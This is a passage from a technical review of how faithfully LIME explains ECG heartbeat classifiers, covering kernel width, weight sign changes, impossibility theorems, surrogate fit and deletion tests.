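In the three-window beat, the network outputs 0.9 if the P wave and the QRS complex are both present and 0.1 otherwise. Removing the P wave lowers the output by 0.8 if the QRS complex is present, which happens with probability $p$, and doesn't change it otherwise. The formula therefore gives the P wave a weight of $0.8p$, and by symmetry the QRS complex gets the same weight.

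The surrogate fit follows from comparing variances. Apart from a common factor of $0.8^2$, the variance of the network's output is $p^2(1-p^2)$. The surrogate has two terms that each account for $p^3(1-p)$ of it, so

$$R^2=\frac{2p^3(1-p)}{p^2(1-p^2)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

When all the altered signals count equally, $p = 0.5$, which gives the earlier weight of 0.40 and $R^2$ of 0.67. With $\sigma = 1$, $p$ is 0.73, so the weight rises to 0.58 and $R^2$ to 0.84. The network hasn't changed, so neither increase gives new information about it.

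The same calculation works for the two networks that previously produced an identical map, one that adds 0.4 for each wave and one that needs only one of the two. The table gives the P wave's weight, with $R^2$ in brackets:

| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Needs both waves | Adds 0.4 for each wave | Needs either wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.40 (0.67) | 0.40 (1) | 0.40 (0.67) |
| 2 | 0.45 (0.72) | 0.40 (1) | 0.35 (0.61) |
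| 1 | 0.58 (0.84) | 0.40 (1) | 0.22 (0.42) |
| 0.5 | 0.79 (0.99) | 0.40 (1) | 0.01 (0.04) |

With a wide kernel, LIME cannot distinguish the three networks. As the kernel width $\sigma$ shrinks, their weights separate clearly and approach 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the real effects of removing the P wave alone. Running LIME at several widths could therefore reveal an interaction that a single map does not show.

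A narrow kernel is not always better. For the network that needs only one of the two waves, it produces a map that shows neither wave as important, although removing both lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.1. For the network that needs both, it makes the surrogate nearly perfect close to the original beat but much less accurate far from it. When neither wave is present, the surrogate's prediction approaches −0.7 as the kernel narrows, while the network outputs 0.1.

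$R^2$ is also a poor guide for choosing the width. The surrogate's typical error in the bottom right cell is tiny, but $R^2$ is only 0.04 there because the network's output barely varies near the original beat.

### Weights that change sign

Changing the kernel width can also change the sign of a wave's weight, and so its colour on the map. Suppose that keeping the T wave raises a network's output by 0.2 when the QRS complex is present and lowers it by 0.3 when the complex is missing, perhaps because an isolated T wave looks like evidence for another diagnosis. The T wave's weight is then $0.2p - 0.3(1-p)$, where $p$ is the kernel-weighted share of samples that keep the QRS complex. The weight is −0.05 with a very wide kernel and +0.07 with $\sigma = 1$, and it crosses zero at about $\sigma = 1.57$. Two researchers using different kernel widths could therefore honestly report opposite conclusions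 about whether the T wave in the same beat supported the diagnosis.

This has happened with trained models. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports a sign change for a smooth regression model trained on chemical measurements of wine. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found another for the word "came" in a document. Its weight was negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the software's default of 0.25. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

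These reversals occur because the window's effect depends on what else is present in the signal, and different kernel widths average that effect over different surroundings. Drawing more altered signals would not remove the reversals, since random sampling does not cause them. The sign can't change for a network that simply adds up separate contributions from each window. It isn't clear how often sign changes occur in ECG networks, but any network that combines evidence from several waves could produce one. Readers can't check for a sign change when a map is reported with no kernel width, or with only one.

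### Why very narrow kernels fail

In practice, making $\sigma$ as small as possible produces a blank map, even though a narrow kernel can recover the real effect of removing one window.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* states that all the weights tend to zero as the kernel width tends to zero. This can't be a general property of the unpenalised fit, since the P wave's weight in the three-window example tends to 0.8. The paper's own result for linear models also doesn't depend on the kernel width. The more likely cause is the ridge penalty in the paper's experiments, which used the software's default of $\lambda = 1$. This penalty is harmless when thousands of altered inputs carry substantial weight, but not when hardly any do.

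The three-window example shows how abruptly this happens. Suppose LIME uses 1,000 altered beats, 125 for each of the eight masks, and a ridge penalty of 1 on the window weights. At $\sigma = 1$, the penalty lowers the P wave's weight by less than 0.01. It lowers the weight from 0.79 to 0.55 at $\sigma = 0.5$, from 0.80 to 0.16 at $\sigma = 0.4$, and from 0.80 to about 0.001 at $\sigma = 0.3$. At $\sigma = 0.3$, a beat that has lost one window has a kernel weight of about 0.000015. The 125 beats that have lost only the P wave together count for far less than the penalty, so the best fit sets every window weight close to zero.

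In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found the same problem with a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) that classified wines. At $\sigma = 0.1$, LIME gave every feature a weight of zero. Nearly all the kernel weight fell on the wine being explained, which left the surrogate almost nothing to fit except one prediction. At the default $\sigma$ of 0.75, LIME ranked the features, but at $\sigma = 100$ it ranked them differently. For the two wines whose fit the paper plotted, the surrogate never explained more than about 60% of the variation in the forest's output.

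Removing the penalty would not fully solve the problem. With nine windows and 1,000 random masks, as in the heartbeat experiments by Neves and colleagues, only about 18 masks remove exactly one window. Any given window has roughly a one-in-seven chance of never being removed alone. A very narrow kernel relies almost entirely on the few signals that have just one window removed.

Gaudel and colleagues propose S-LIME, which fades windows of the signal instead of removing them. For a time series, it multiplies each window by a random number between $1-\sigma$ and 1, and it counts all the altered signals equally. At $\sigma = 0.1$, every wave keeps at least 90% of its height. The altered signals look much more like real ECGs than signals with flat gaps do. If the network is smooth near the original signal, then as $\sigma$ shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the rates at which the network's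 output changes as each window fades.

However, S-LIME with a small $\sigma$ measures the effect of small changes to a wave, which can differ from the effect of removing it. A network might respond to whether a P wave is present but not to a 5% reduction in its size, and S-LIME would then give the wave a weight of zero. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models whose output changes in steps, such as random forests, and suggest a larger $\sigma$ for them. A very confident neural network can behave in much the same way because its output barely responds to small changes.

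### Linear models and ignored windows

The theorems also establish cases in which LIME is right. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that if the output is a weighted sum of the input values, $f(x)=\sum_t \lambda_t x_t$, then the unpenalised weight of part $j$ tends to

$$w_j=\sum_{t\in j}\lambda_t\,(x_t-r_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the replacement value at position $t$. This is exactly the change in output when that part is replaced, and the kernel width does not affect it. It applies to windows as well as image patches. The vanishing feature in Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper therefore has no counterpart for a linear model of masked windows. It arose from the way that their version of LIME combined bins with distances between the raw inputs.

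A window that the network ignores also gets a weight of zero in the limit of infinitely many random masks, because replacing it never changes the output and both averages in the formula for $w_j$ are therefore equal. With a finite number of masks, the weight is only close to zero. This guarantee holds for deep networks too. It is probably the most useful one for an ECG, because unpenalised LIME with enough samples will not show a dependence on a window that has no effect.

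A weight of zero does not show that the network ignores a window. One reason, which follows from the linear formula, is that LIME cannot detect a window's effect if the replacement resembles the original. Suppose a network detects a raised ST segment from its average voltage. If LIME replaces the window with the window's own mean, as the image version does by default, the average voltage stays the same and the weight is zero, even though the diagnosis depends entirely on that window. Replacing it with the mean across the training beats, as Neves and colleagues did, would leave a difference for LIME to measure.

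Deep networks are not linear over the large change from an intact wave to a flat line, so the linear result only suggests how LIME behaves on them. Garreau and Mardaoui tested how far it extends. If a network is smooth enough, LIME's weights should resemble integrated gradients added up over each patch. They compared the five highest-ranked patches from the two methods, dividing the number in common by the number that appeared in either list. The average score was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for one with 12 layers and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier with 159 layers. A score of 0.35 means two or three shared patches out of five. Random choice would score about 0.05, so the two methods still agree more than chance would predict, but the theory for simple models becomes less accurate as networks grow.

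### Evidence that covers many windows

Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the weights for a detector that outputs 1 only if a whole shape is present. If the shape lies in a single patch, that patch gets a weight of 1. If it extends over $m$ patches, each gets about $1/2^{m-1}$ when the kernel is wide. The weights don't depend on how much of the shape each patch contains, so if even a few of its pixels fall in a second patch, the weight of the first drops by about half.

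In an ECG, a fixed grid can spread one QRS complex over three windows, as in the heartbeat experiments. If a network needed the complete complex, each window would get a quarter of the true effect. The map would show a broad, pale band, and the two outer windows would look as important as the middle one, which contains nearly all of the complex.

Redundant evidence is a worse problem. Suppose a network diagnoses a heart attack whenever it finds mains hum in at least one of ten windows, and that finding hum raises its output by 0.8. Removing one window then matters only if the other nine are already gone. The weight of each window is $0.8(1-p)^9$, which is 0.0016 with a very wide kernel and about 0.000006 with $\sigma = 1$. Ordinary sampling noise would hide weights this small. The map would be essentially blank, or would show lesser influences on the network, even though hum alone determines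 the diagnosis.

A real network is unlikely to follow such a clean rule. Still, the faults an auditor most wants to find, such as electrical interference or noise characteristic of one machine, tend to run through the whole recording. A diagnostic sign that occurs in every beat of a ten-second ECG poses the same problem. Larger windows help, and so does treating the QRS complexes of all the beats as one part. If the auditor suspects hum, filtering it out of the entire recording would reveal the full 0.8 in a single test.

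### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some theorems apply to whole families of explanation methods. Their assumptions are too narrow to rule out faithful explanations altogether, despite how their titles can sound.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* contains a "no free lunch" theorem for surrogates. Let $d(f,G)$ be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in the class $G$ can achieve over all inputs when approximating the network $f$. However well a surrogate from $G$ fits one neighbourhood of the input, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f,G)$. In the three-window example, every linear surrogate is wrong by at least 0.2 on some mask. The theorem implies that no linear surrogate is accurate everywhere for a nonlinear network, but it doesn't rule out one that is accurate near a particular ECG.

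*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated, as the leads of an ECG are. The computer-checked proof relies on there being many equally good models. It limits how well one ranking can describe all of those models, but not how well LIME can describe a single trained network.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down, further than the prediction alone does, how the model might behave on a random sample of inputs. A gradient is uninformative if a person knows only that the model is differentiable, because anyone could alter such a model in a tiny region around the input, giving it any gradient there, without changing its predictions on the sample. The gradient becomes informative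 if the person also knows limits on how steep the model is and how quickly its slope can change. Likewise, SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth is limited.

Günther and colleagues describe LIME as a variant of the gradient but prove no separate theorem about it, and their setting is tabular data. LIME on windows uses large changes, so the trick of altering a tiny region doesn't apply directly. But it still summarises 512 possible outputs with nine weights and an intercept, which don't directly constrain the model's output for any other patient's ECG. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying further facts with an explanation, such as how stable the model is around the input, which seems sensible for ECG maps as well.

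*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the strongest result, which covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise-linear functions, which is true of neural networks.

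Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any score a feature can receive, the class contains two models in which it has that score, one whose output rises when the feature increases slightly and one whose output falls. So no rule for predicting the direction from the score can be guaranteed to beat guessing across all the models. The theorem does not imply that every trained network is such a bad case, or that SHAP miscalculates the quantity it defines.

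LIME falls outside the theorem because it isn't complete. In the three-window example with $\sigma = 1$, its weights add up to 1.17, but the output for the intact beat exceeds that for the empty one by only 0.8. This doesn't guarantee that LIME works, though. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution scores could predict which way a feature would move the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no better on images. Their version of LIME added small amounts of noise and scored single pixels, so the image result is a reason for caution about deep networks but doesn't measure how well LIME works on ECG windows.

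They recommend deciding exactly what to learn about the model and then testing for it directly. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too quickly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. Testing the effect of removing windows takes far fewer runs. One extra run gives the exact effect of replacing the P wave with a flat line, nine runs do the same for every window in a heartbeat, and 36 more cover every pair. Those 45 runs would distinguish all three networks that shared a map, without requiring anyone to choose a surrogate, kernel width or penalty. The results would still depend on the choice of windows and replacement values, and on how the network reacts to signals it has never seen.

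## Surrogate fit and deletion tests on ECG classifiers

There is no ground truth for what a trained ECG network relies on, so researchers usually judge explanations with two measurements that don't need one. Surrogate fit measures how closely LIME's linear model matches the network on altered copies of the signal. A deletion test removes the windows that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the network's output or accuracy falls. LIME has done fairly well on both with single heartbeats, but good results on either are weaker evidence of faithfulness than they appear.

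### How well LIME's surrogate fits

Neves and colleagues measured surrogate fit on their MIT-BIH heartbeats, each cut into nine windows. Their main network read the raw voltages and labelled each beat as ectopic or not. It reached an F1 score of 90.3% on patients it had not seen in training. (F1 combines precision, the share of positive calls that are right, with recall, the share of true cases found.)

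They then compared LIME's surrogate with the network, treating the network's own labels as the truth. They also reported $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

| Replacement value | F1 agreement with the network's labels | Mean $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.9% | 0.59 |
| Zero | 97.1% | 0.66 |
| Noise | 98.5% | 0.57 |

They concluded that LIME was "adequately approximating the complex model". The F1 scores are weak evidence for this because they only measure whether the surrogate and the network assign the same labels. The labels match whenever both outputs fall on the same side of the cut-off, however far apart the outputs are.

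In the three-window beat, a surrogate's labels can match the network's even when its outputs are wrong. For the network that needs both the P wave and the QRS complex, the surrogate is off by 0.2 on every output and halves the effect of removing the P wave. Yet with a cut-off of 0.5, its labels always agree with the network's, and its $R^2$ of 0.67 is about the best value in the heartbeat experiments. The labels also always agree for the network that needs only one of the two waves, although removing the P wave alone has no effect on that network's output.

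The same gap between the two measures appears in the real results. Neves and colleagues also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a beat from the five most similar training beats. When the classifier received both the voltages and their slope, and LIME used noise as the replacement, F1 agreement was 95.7% but $R^2$ was only 0.20.

Even the F1 scores should be read with care. With zero replacement on the main network, precision was 85.6%, so about one in seven of the surrogate's positive predictions didn't match the network's. The published F1 scores for this network are also higher than its precision and recall would give for a single class, so they are probably some kind of average over both classes.

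$R^2$ is the more informative measure. At an $R^2$ of 0.59, the surrogate's typical error is about 64% of the typical spread of the network's outputs, compared with 100% for always guessing the average output. The fit also varied between beats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.20, so it was probably much worse for some beats.

With zero or mean replacement, the network's output depends only on which windows are missing, so the shortfall in $R^2$ must come from interactions between windows or from the lasso penalty. Running the network on all 512 masks and fitting the surrogate without a penalty would separate the two causes. Noise replacement adds random variation that a surrogate cannot predict from the masks, which may be why it gave the lowest $R^2$ for all four classifiers that Neves and colleagues tested.

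Even when the surrogate fits poorly, each weight is still the average effect of removing its window, provided the surrogate was fitted without a penalty. A low $R^2$ means that this effect varies a lot with which other windows are missing, so the average may not describe any particular beat very well. The results therefore support using LIME to guess which label the network will give, but they don't support reading a window's colour as the size of its effect.

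### Would a non-linear surrogate help?

One response to poor fit is to use a more flexible surrogate. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) propose HF-LIME, whose surrogate is a sum of hinge functions such as $\max(0, x-t)$, which is zero until the input $x$ reaches $t$ and then rises linearly. Products of hinges can represent interactions. HF-LIME also samples altered inputs from a ball around the original, whereas LIME samples widely and gives distant inputs less weight.

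Shrestha and colleagues compared the surrogates with three kinds of classifier on five tabular datasets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease). They measured the root mean squared error, the typical gap between the surrogate's output and the classifier's. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's. LEMON, an earlier method that combines the ball sampling with a linear surrogate, already had an error 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling accounts for most of the improvement and the non-linear surrogate for the rest. On the wine data, with a neural network and LIME's default kernel width, the error was 0.50 for LIME, 0.27 for LEMON and 0.20 for HF-LIME, which is still a large error in a probability.

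It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to ECG windows. Each window is either kept or removed, and any function of a single 0-or-1 value is already linear, so individual hinges would add nothing. Products of hinges would help, because the formula $0.1 + 0.8\,z'_P z'_{QRS}$, where each $z'$ is 1 if the wave is present, reproduces the three-window network exactly. But a coloured trace drawn from that formula would have the same difficulty as before, since the 0.8 belongs to the pair and not to either wave. The ball sampling has no direct counterpart for masks, though it might suit a method like S-LIME that fades windows gradually.

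Fit measures how closely the surrogate matches the classifier across all the altered signals together, so even a better fit would not directly show whether the highest-ranked window matters most.

### How a deletion test works

A full deletion test removes parts of the signal one after another and records the probability of the original class at each step. It does this twice, once starting with the most relevant part according to the explanation and once starting with the least relevant. If the ranking is good, the probability should collapse quickly in the first run and hold up in the second. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, summarise the difference as the degradation score,

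$$\mathrm{DS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(q_i^{\text{least}}-q_i^{\text{most}}\Big),$$

where $m$ is the number of steps and $q_i$ is the probability after removing $i$ parts in the given order. This is the average gap between the two curves. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means that the ranking is no better than chance.

The three networks that shared a LIME map in the three-window example also share a degradation score. The map ranks the P wave and the QRS complex equally, so the calculation below puts the P wave first:

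| Network | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both waves | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Adds 0.4 for each wave | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Needs either wave | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.27 |

The map ranks the windows correctly in all three cases. The degradation score depends only on that ranking, so it doesn't show whether the map gives the wrong size for an effect or hides an interaction. The curves differ between the cases, so publishing them would give readers more information than the score alone.

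The example also shows why good scores can look low. If the test removes everything, both curves end at the same point, so the gap between them can be wide only partway through. The highest average score was 0.33 across the networks, datasets and named replacement methods that Baer and colleagues tried.

### Deletion results on heartbeats

Neves and colleagues used a simpler version. For each beat, they altered only the window that the explanation method ranked highest, then recalculated the network's F1 score against the true labels. They did this for LIME, SHAP and a permutation method, and also for randomly chosen windows. The permutation method fills one window at a time with values from beats of the opposite class and records the average drop in probability.

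They altered the top window in three ways: setting it to zero, inverting it (subtracting each value from the beat's maximum), and reversing it in time. The table gives the fall in F1, in percentage points, for the main network:

| Method | Set to zero | Inverted | Reversed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 61.0 | 80.2 | 4.3 |
| SHAP | 47.8 | 38.5 | 2.4 |
| LIME | 37.9 | 35.1 | 1.7 |
| Random | 12.7 | 23.2 | 1.6 |

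Zeroing LIME's top window did three times as much damage as zeroing a random one, so LIME's ranking clearly contains some information about the network. But zeroing the permutation method's top window did much more damage than zeroing LIME's.

The test favours the permutation method because both alter one window and leave the other eight intact. LIME averages a window's effect over beats that are missing several other windows, so its result on this test doesn't necessarily mean it failed at its own task. A researcher could do well on the test by zeroing each of the nine windows in turn and picking the one that lowers the probability most.

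Random windows are also a weak comparison. Each beat is centred on the QRS peak, so a rule that always picked the middle window would nearly always remove most of the QRS complex. It might well outperform random choice by a wide margin without using the network. Neves and colleagues did not test such a rule, so their results can't show how much of LIME's advantage comes from the network and how much from the fact that QRS complexes usually matter.

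The same weakness appears in *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026), in which Fatima, Abadian and colleagues tested Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on MIT-BIH beats. Removing the top-ranked 20% of the signal lowered the network's confidence by 42.6%, compared with 12.4% for random removal. Restoring the top 30% brought back 91.3% of the original confidence. They take this as confirmation that the explanations are informative. But the QRS complex received 61.4% of the total importance, so a fixed rule that always picked the QRS complex might have done about as well. The paper's discussion also contains what looks like a stray chatbot reply about the length of the text, which is a reason to treat its figures with some caution.

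Earlier results for LIME were much worse. In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) ran deletion tests on ten datasets, including MIT-BIH, altering the time points that scored above a threshold such as the 90th percentile. On a small convolutional network, zeroing the points LIME selected reduced accuracy by an average of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for random points. On larger networks the reductions were 0.02 and 0.13, so LIME did worse than random selection. They described LIME's results as "terrible" in all cases and attributed them to the large number of inputs and the linear surrogate.

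However, their LIME scored single time points, which are usually too small to affect a network's output much, while Neves and colleagues scored windows. The networks and datasets also differed, but the contrast suggests that the 2019 result reflects the use of single time points more than LIME in general.

### When two tests disagree

Neves and colleagues also compared the explanations with shapelets, short stretches of signal that separate the classes well. They trained a separate classifier to find the shapelets, then measured their overlap with each method's top window using the Jaccard index, which is the number of samples in both divided by the number in either.

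On the main network, the permutation method clearly won the zeroing test but came last on overlap with the shapelets, averaging only 0.07, below the 0.11 for random windows. SHAP still scored higher than LIME, 0.36 to 0.26.

The deletion test is probably the better guide because it at least involves the network being explained. Shapelets show what a different classifier used, and the network may use something else. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the shapelet classifier, which had an F1 score of 87.6%, is far from being the ground truth.

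The two tests sometimes agree. For a network that sorted beats into four types and received both the voltages and their slope, LIME came first on both tests. Its overlap with the shapelets was 0.88, and zeroing its top window lowered performance by 59.7 points. Zeroing SHAP's top window lowered performance by only 8.6 points, although SHAP had beaten LIME in this test on the main network. Neves and colleagues found that SHAP often gave the highest score to the last window of the beat. The ranking of the methods on one heartbeat network therefore may not hold for another, even with the same recordings and windows.

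Small changes to the test can also change which method scores better. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, compared LIME and SHAP on a network that read heartbeats from one patient with heart failure. They disturbed every point of the beat slightly, with larger disturbances where the explanation gave higher scores, and measured the average loss of accuracy. They scaled the disturbances by the height of a reference signal. For normal beats, LIME led 0.413 to 0.398 when the reference was the beat itself, but SHAP led 0.461 to 0.399 when the reference was a typical abnormal beat. SHAP did better overall, but reporting only one version of the test could have made either method look better.

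### Signals that no patient produces

The main objection to deletion tests is that removing a window creates an off-distribution input, a signal unlike any in the training data. Replacing a QRS complex with a flat gap removes evidence, but it also adds an unfamiliar feature, often with a sudden step at each end. If the model's predicted probability falls, the test can't separate the effect of the missing wave from the effect of the gap.

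In *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025) report early experiments in which networks' class probabilities dropped from 1 to 0 after minimal changes to the signals, whether or not the changed parts were relevant. They attribute this to an unsuitable replacement method that shifted the signals away from the training data.

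The heartbeat results contain a likely example. On the four-class network that also received the slope, inverting LIME's top window lowered F1 by 27.3 points, while inverting a random window lowered it by 56.7. This gap more plausibly comes from the shapes that inversion creates than from lost evidence, because the same LIME choices did best when Neves and colleagues set the window to zero. Inversion subtracts the signal from the beat's maximum, which turns a flat baseline into a plateau about as high as the QRS peak. A random window usually lies away from the peak, so inverting it tends to create a shape that no heart produces.

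LIME has the same problem, because it fits its weights to signals with gaps. Suppose a network tells normal from ectopic beats by the shape of the T wave, but also labels a beat ectopic if its QRS complex is missing. Every real beat has a QRS complex, so the second rule never affects a patient. LIME would still give the QRS complex of a normal beat a large weight, because removing it changes the output. A deletion test would then confirm the weight, and the surrogate might fit well too. All three results would correctly describe how the network treats beats with gaps, but they wouldn't explain why it called the original beat normal.

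Using different replacements for the explanation and the test only partly avoids this circularity. For the main network, Neves and colleagues used mean replacement to compute LIME's maps and zeros to test them, but both replace a wave with a flat line.

### Attempts to fix the test

The simplest remedy is to replace the deleted segment with a more natural signal. A straight line between the two ends of the gap removes the sudden steps, but a line through the QRS complex still leaves an unrealistic beat. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) use a test that fills the gap with values from the average signal of the opposite class. For an ectopic beat, the replacement would be a more normal-looking wave. This could still leave a step at the edges of the gap, and an average of many beats is smoother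 than any real one.

Šimić and colleagues recommend using several replacement methods together. They tried 23 of them with 12 explanation methods and five kinds of network, and found that the best replacement depended on the data and on what the network had learned to rely on. Researchers therefore can't just copy the choice from an earlier paper. If the explanations rank in the same order under many replacements, that ranking is less likely to be an accident of one of them. However, the replacements could still share a fault, such as producing sudden steps in the signal.

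They also advise against relying only on a test that removes the most relevant parts first, since that curve could fall entirely because the altered inputs are strange. If the curve falls just as fast when the least relevant parts are removed first, the replacement values are probably the cause. They compare explanations by combining the size of the gap between the two curves, weighted towards the early steps, with how consistently the gap appears across signals.

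Comparing the two deletion orders works best if removing any window makes the signal equally unusual, which is doubtful for an ECG. Zeroing a flat stretch that is already near zero changes almost nothing, while zeroing a QRS complex changes the beat drastically. An explanation that ranks tall spikes first could score well for this reason alone. A stricter comparison would alter high-ranked and low-ranked windows by the same amount.

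Papadeas and colleagues found that the choice of replacement values usually made little difference to SHAP explanations' scores, though it mattered for some pairs of dataset and classifier. In those cases, the result could depend on the match between the values SHAP used to build the explanation and those used in the test. Their data came from hand gestures, eye movements, exercise and starlight, and they did not test LIME. They also found that equal-length windows usually scored as well as or better than windows from more elaborate methods, including LIMESegment's. This supports using a simple grid in the heartbeat experiments, at least as far as deletion scores can support it.

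Retraining deals with the strangeness more directly, because the training data then include gaps too. The researcher removes the top-ranked parts from the training recordings as well, trains a new network on the altered recordings and measures its accuracy. However, the explanation described the original network, not the new one. If the P wave and the QRS complex carry overlapping information, the new network can learn to use whichever remains, and its accuracy may hardly fall even if the original relied entirely on the deleted one.

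A milder version adds the test's noise to some of the original training data, so that the network under study has already been trained on such alterations. Šimić and colleagues object that this doesn't help someone who has to assess a finished network. In preliminary results from Papadeas and colleagues, adding the noise also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that were not deep networks.

Another approach tests explanations on separate classifiers. In *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024) alter the test signals according to the explanation and measure how much accuracy a committee of independently trained classifiers loses. This makes the result less dependent on one network's quirks, but an audit needs to find those quirks. If one hospital's network relied on mains hum and the committee did not, a faithful map that highlighted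 the hum would get a poor score.

Sometimes it is better to change the signal in a way that could occur in a real recording. Neves and colleagues examined supraventricular beats (early beats that start above the ventricles) that their network had wrongly classified as normal. LIME highlighted the QRS region in these beats and in similar ones that the network got right. The only visible difference was that the peak came slightly earlier in the beats it got right. When the researchers shifted the misclassified beats in time, the network classified them correctly.

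A shifted heartbeat still looks like a heartbeat, so an unnatural-looking input is unlikely to explain the result. The experiment also found a difference that the map could not show, because the highlighted region was the same in both groups and only its timing differed. LIME helped suggest where to look, but the evidence came from shifting the heartbeat.

### Scores that differ between classes

An average deletion score can also hide that the test works for only one diagnosis. Baer and colleagues studied this with two kinds of deep network on four sets of industrial and electrical recordings. On one dataset, three of the better explanation methods scored clearly above zero for signals in one class and close to zero for the other.

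A network may associate the replacement value used in a deletion test with a particular class. Suppose an ECG network treats a flat stretch as a sign of a normal beat. Flattening the important part of an ectopic beat would push the output towards normal, so the explanation would get a good score. Flattening the important part of a normal beat would leave the output unchanged, so even a perfect explanation would get a bad score. The method would then appear to explain ectopic beats better than normal ones, but the difference would come from the replacement value.

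To expose the problem, Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between the class averages:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c=\overline{\mathrm{DS}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\big|.$$

If the classes are the same size, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class averages. In one case, a method that occludes parts of the signal had an average score of 0.141 and an adjusted score of 0.002, so one class scored about 0.28 and the other almost zero. The replacements with the best overall scores often had the largest differences between classes, so choosing a replacement for its high score could make the problem worse.

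Baer and colleagues did not test ECGs or LIME, but heartbeat data seem especially prone to this problem. About 89% of the labelled beats in MIT-BIH are non-ectopic. Neves and colleagues reduced the imbalance before their experiments. Without that step, a study could report a good average even if its test was uninformative about the ectopic beats, which a doctor most needs the network to get right. Reporting results separately for each class would take no extra work.

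Separate scores would still not show whether the difference comes from the explanations or from the test. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, investigated this using artificial signals in which they had planted the pattern that separated the classes. In seven of eight datasets, the explanations located the pattern better in the class where it was stronger or longer. In six of the eight, the deletion scores were better for the opposite class. Across individual signals, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a good deletion score was weak evidence that an explanation had found the planted pattern.

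The disagreement means that a deletion score can't replace a check against a known answer. It doesn't prove that the deletion scores were wrong, because a network may need only the edge of a pattern, and a faithful explanation would then highlight the edge and miss the rest. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their three methods did not include LIME.

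## Tests where the important part of the signal is known

If researchers know in advance which part of a signal matters, they can check an explanation more directly by seeing whether it highlights that part in an ordinary recording. Unlike a deletion test, this scoring doesn't remove any of the signal, so an unnatural gap can't inflate the score.

Researchers usually know which part of the signal determines the correct label, but the network may use a different part. Suppose the label depends on whether a recording contains an early beat. A network could recognise the shape of that beat, or it could detect the long pause that often follows. If it uses the pause, a faithful map will highlight the pause and fail the test. Researchers can avoid this problem only when the model is simple enough for them to see directly what it uses.

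### Text classifiers with a readable answer

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on logistic regressions and decision trees trained to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They restricted each model to at most ten words per review, so they could list the words the model used for every prediction. LIME then picked ten words for each review, using 15,000 altered copies of it. On average, its picks included more than 90% of the words the model used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

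They also tried a greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes. It did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, because removing one word at a time often had no effect on the prediction. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect a word whose effect depends on other words.

This test is good evidence of faithfulness because the correct answer comes from the model itself. It is weaker evidence about ECG networks. The score is recall, which doesn't count false alarms. If a model used four words and LIME listed those four and six others, recall would be 100%. A logistic regression is also close to the linear surrogate that LIME fits. Finally, a review with some words missing is still a fairly normal input for a classifier that only checks which words occur, but a heartbeat with no QRS complex is not a normal input for an ECG network.

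In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost identical but whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. A simple program simulated a user choosing between the two forests. It distrusted any artificial word that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on words it distrusted. The program found the better forest more reliably with LIME than with the greedy method.

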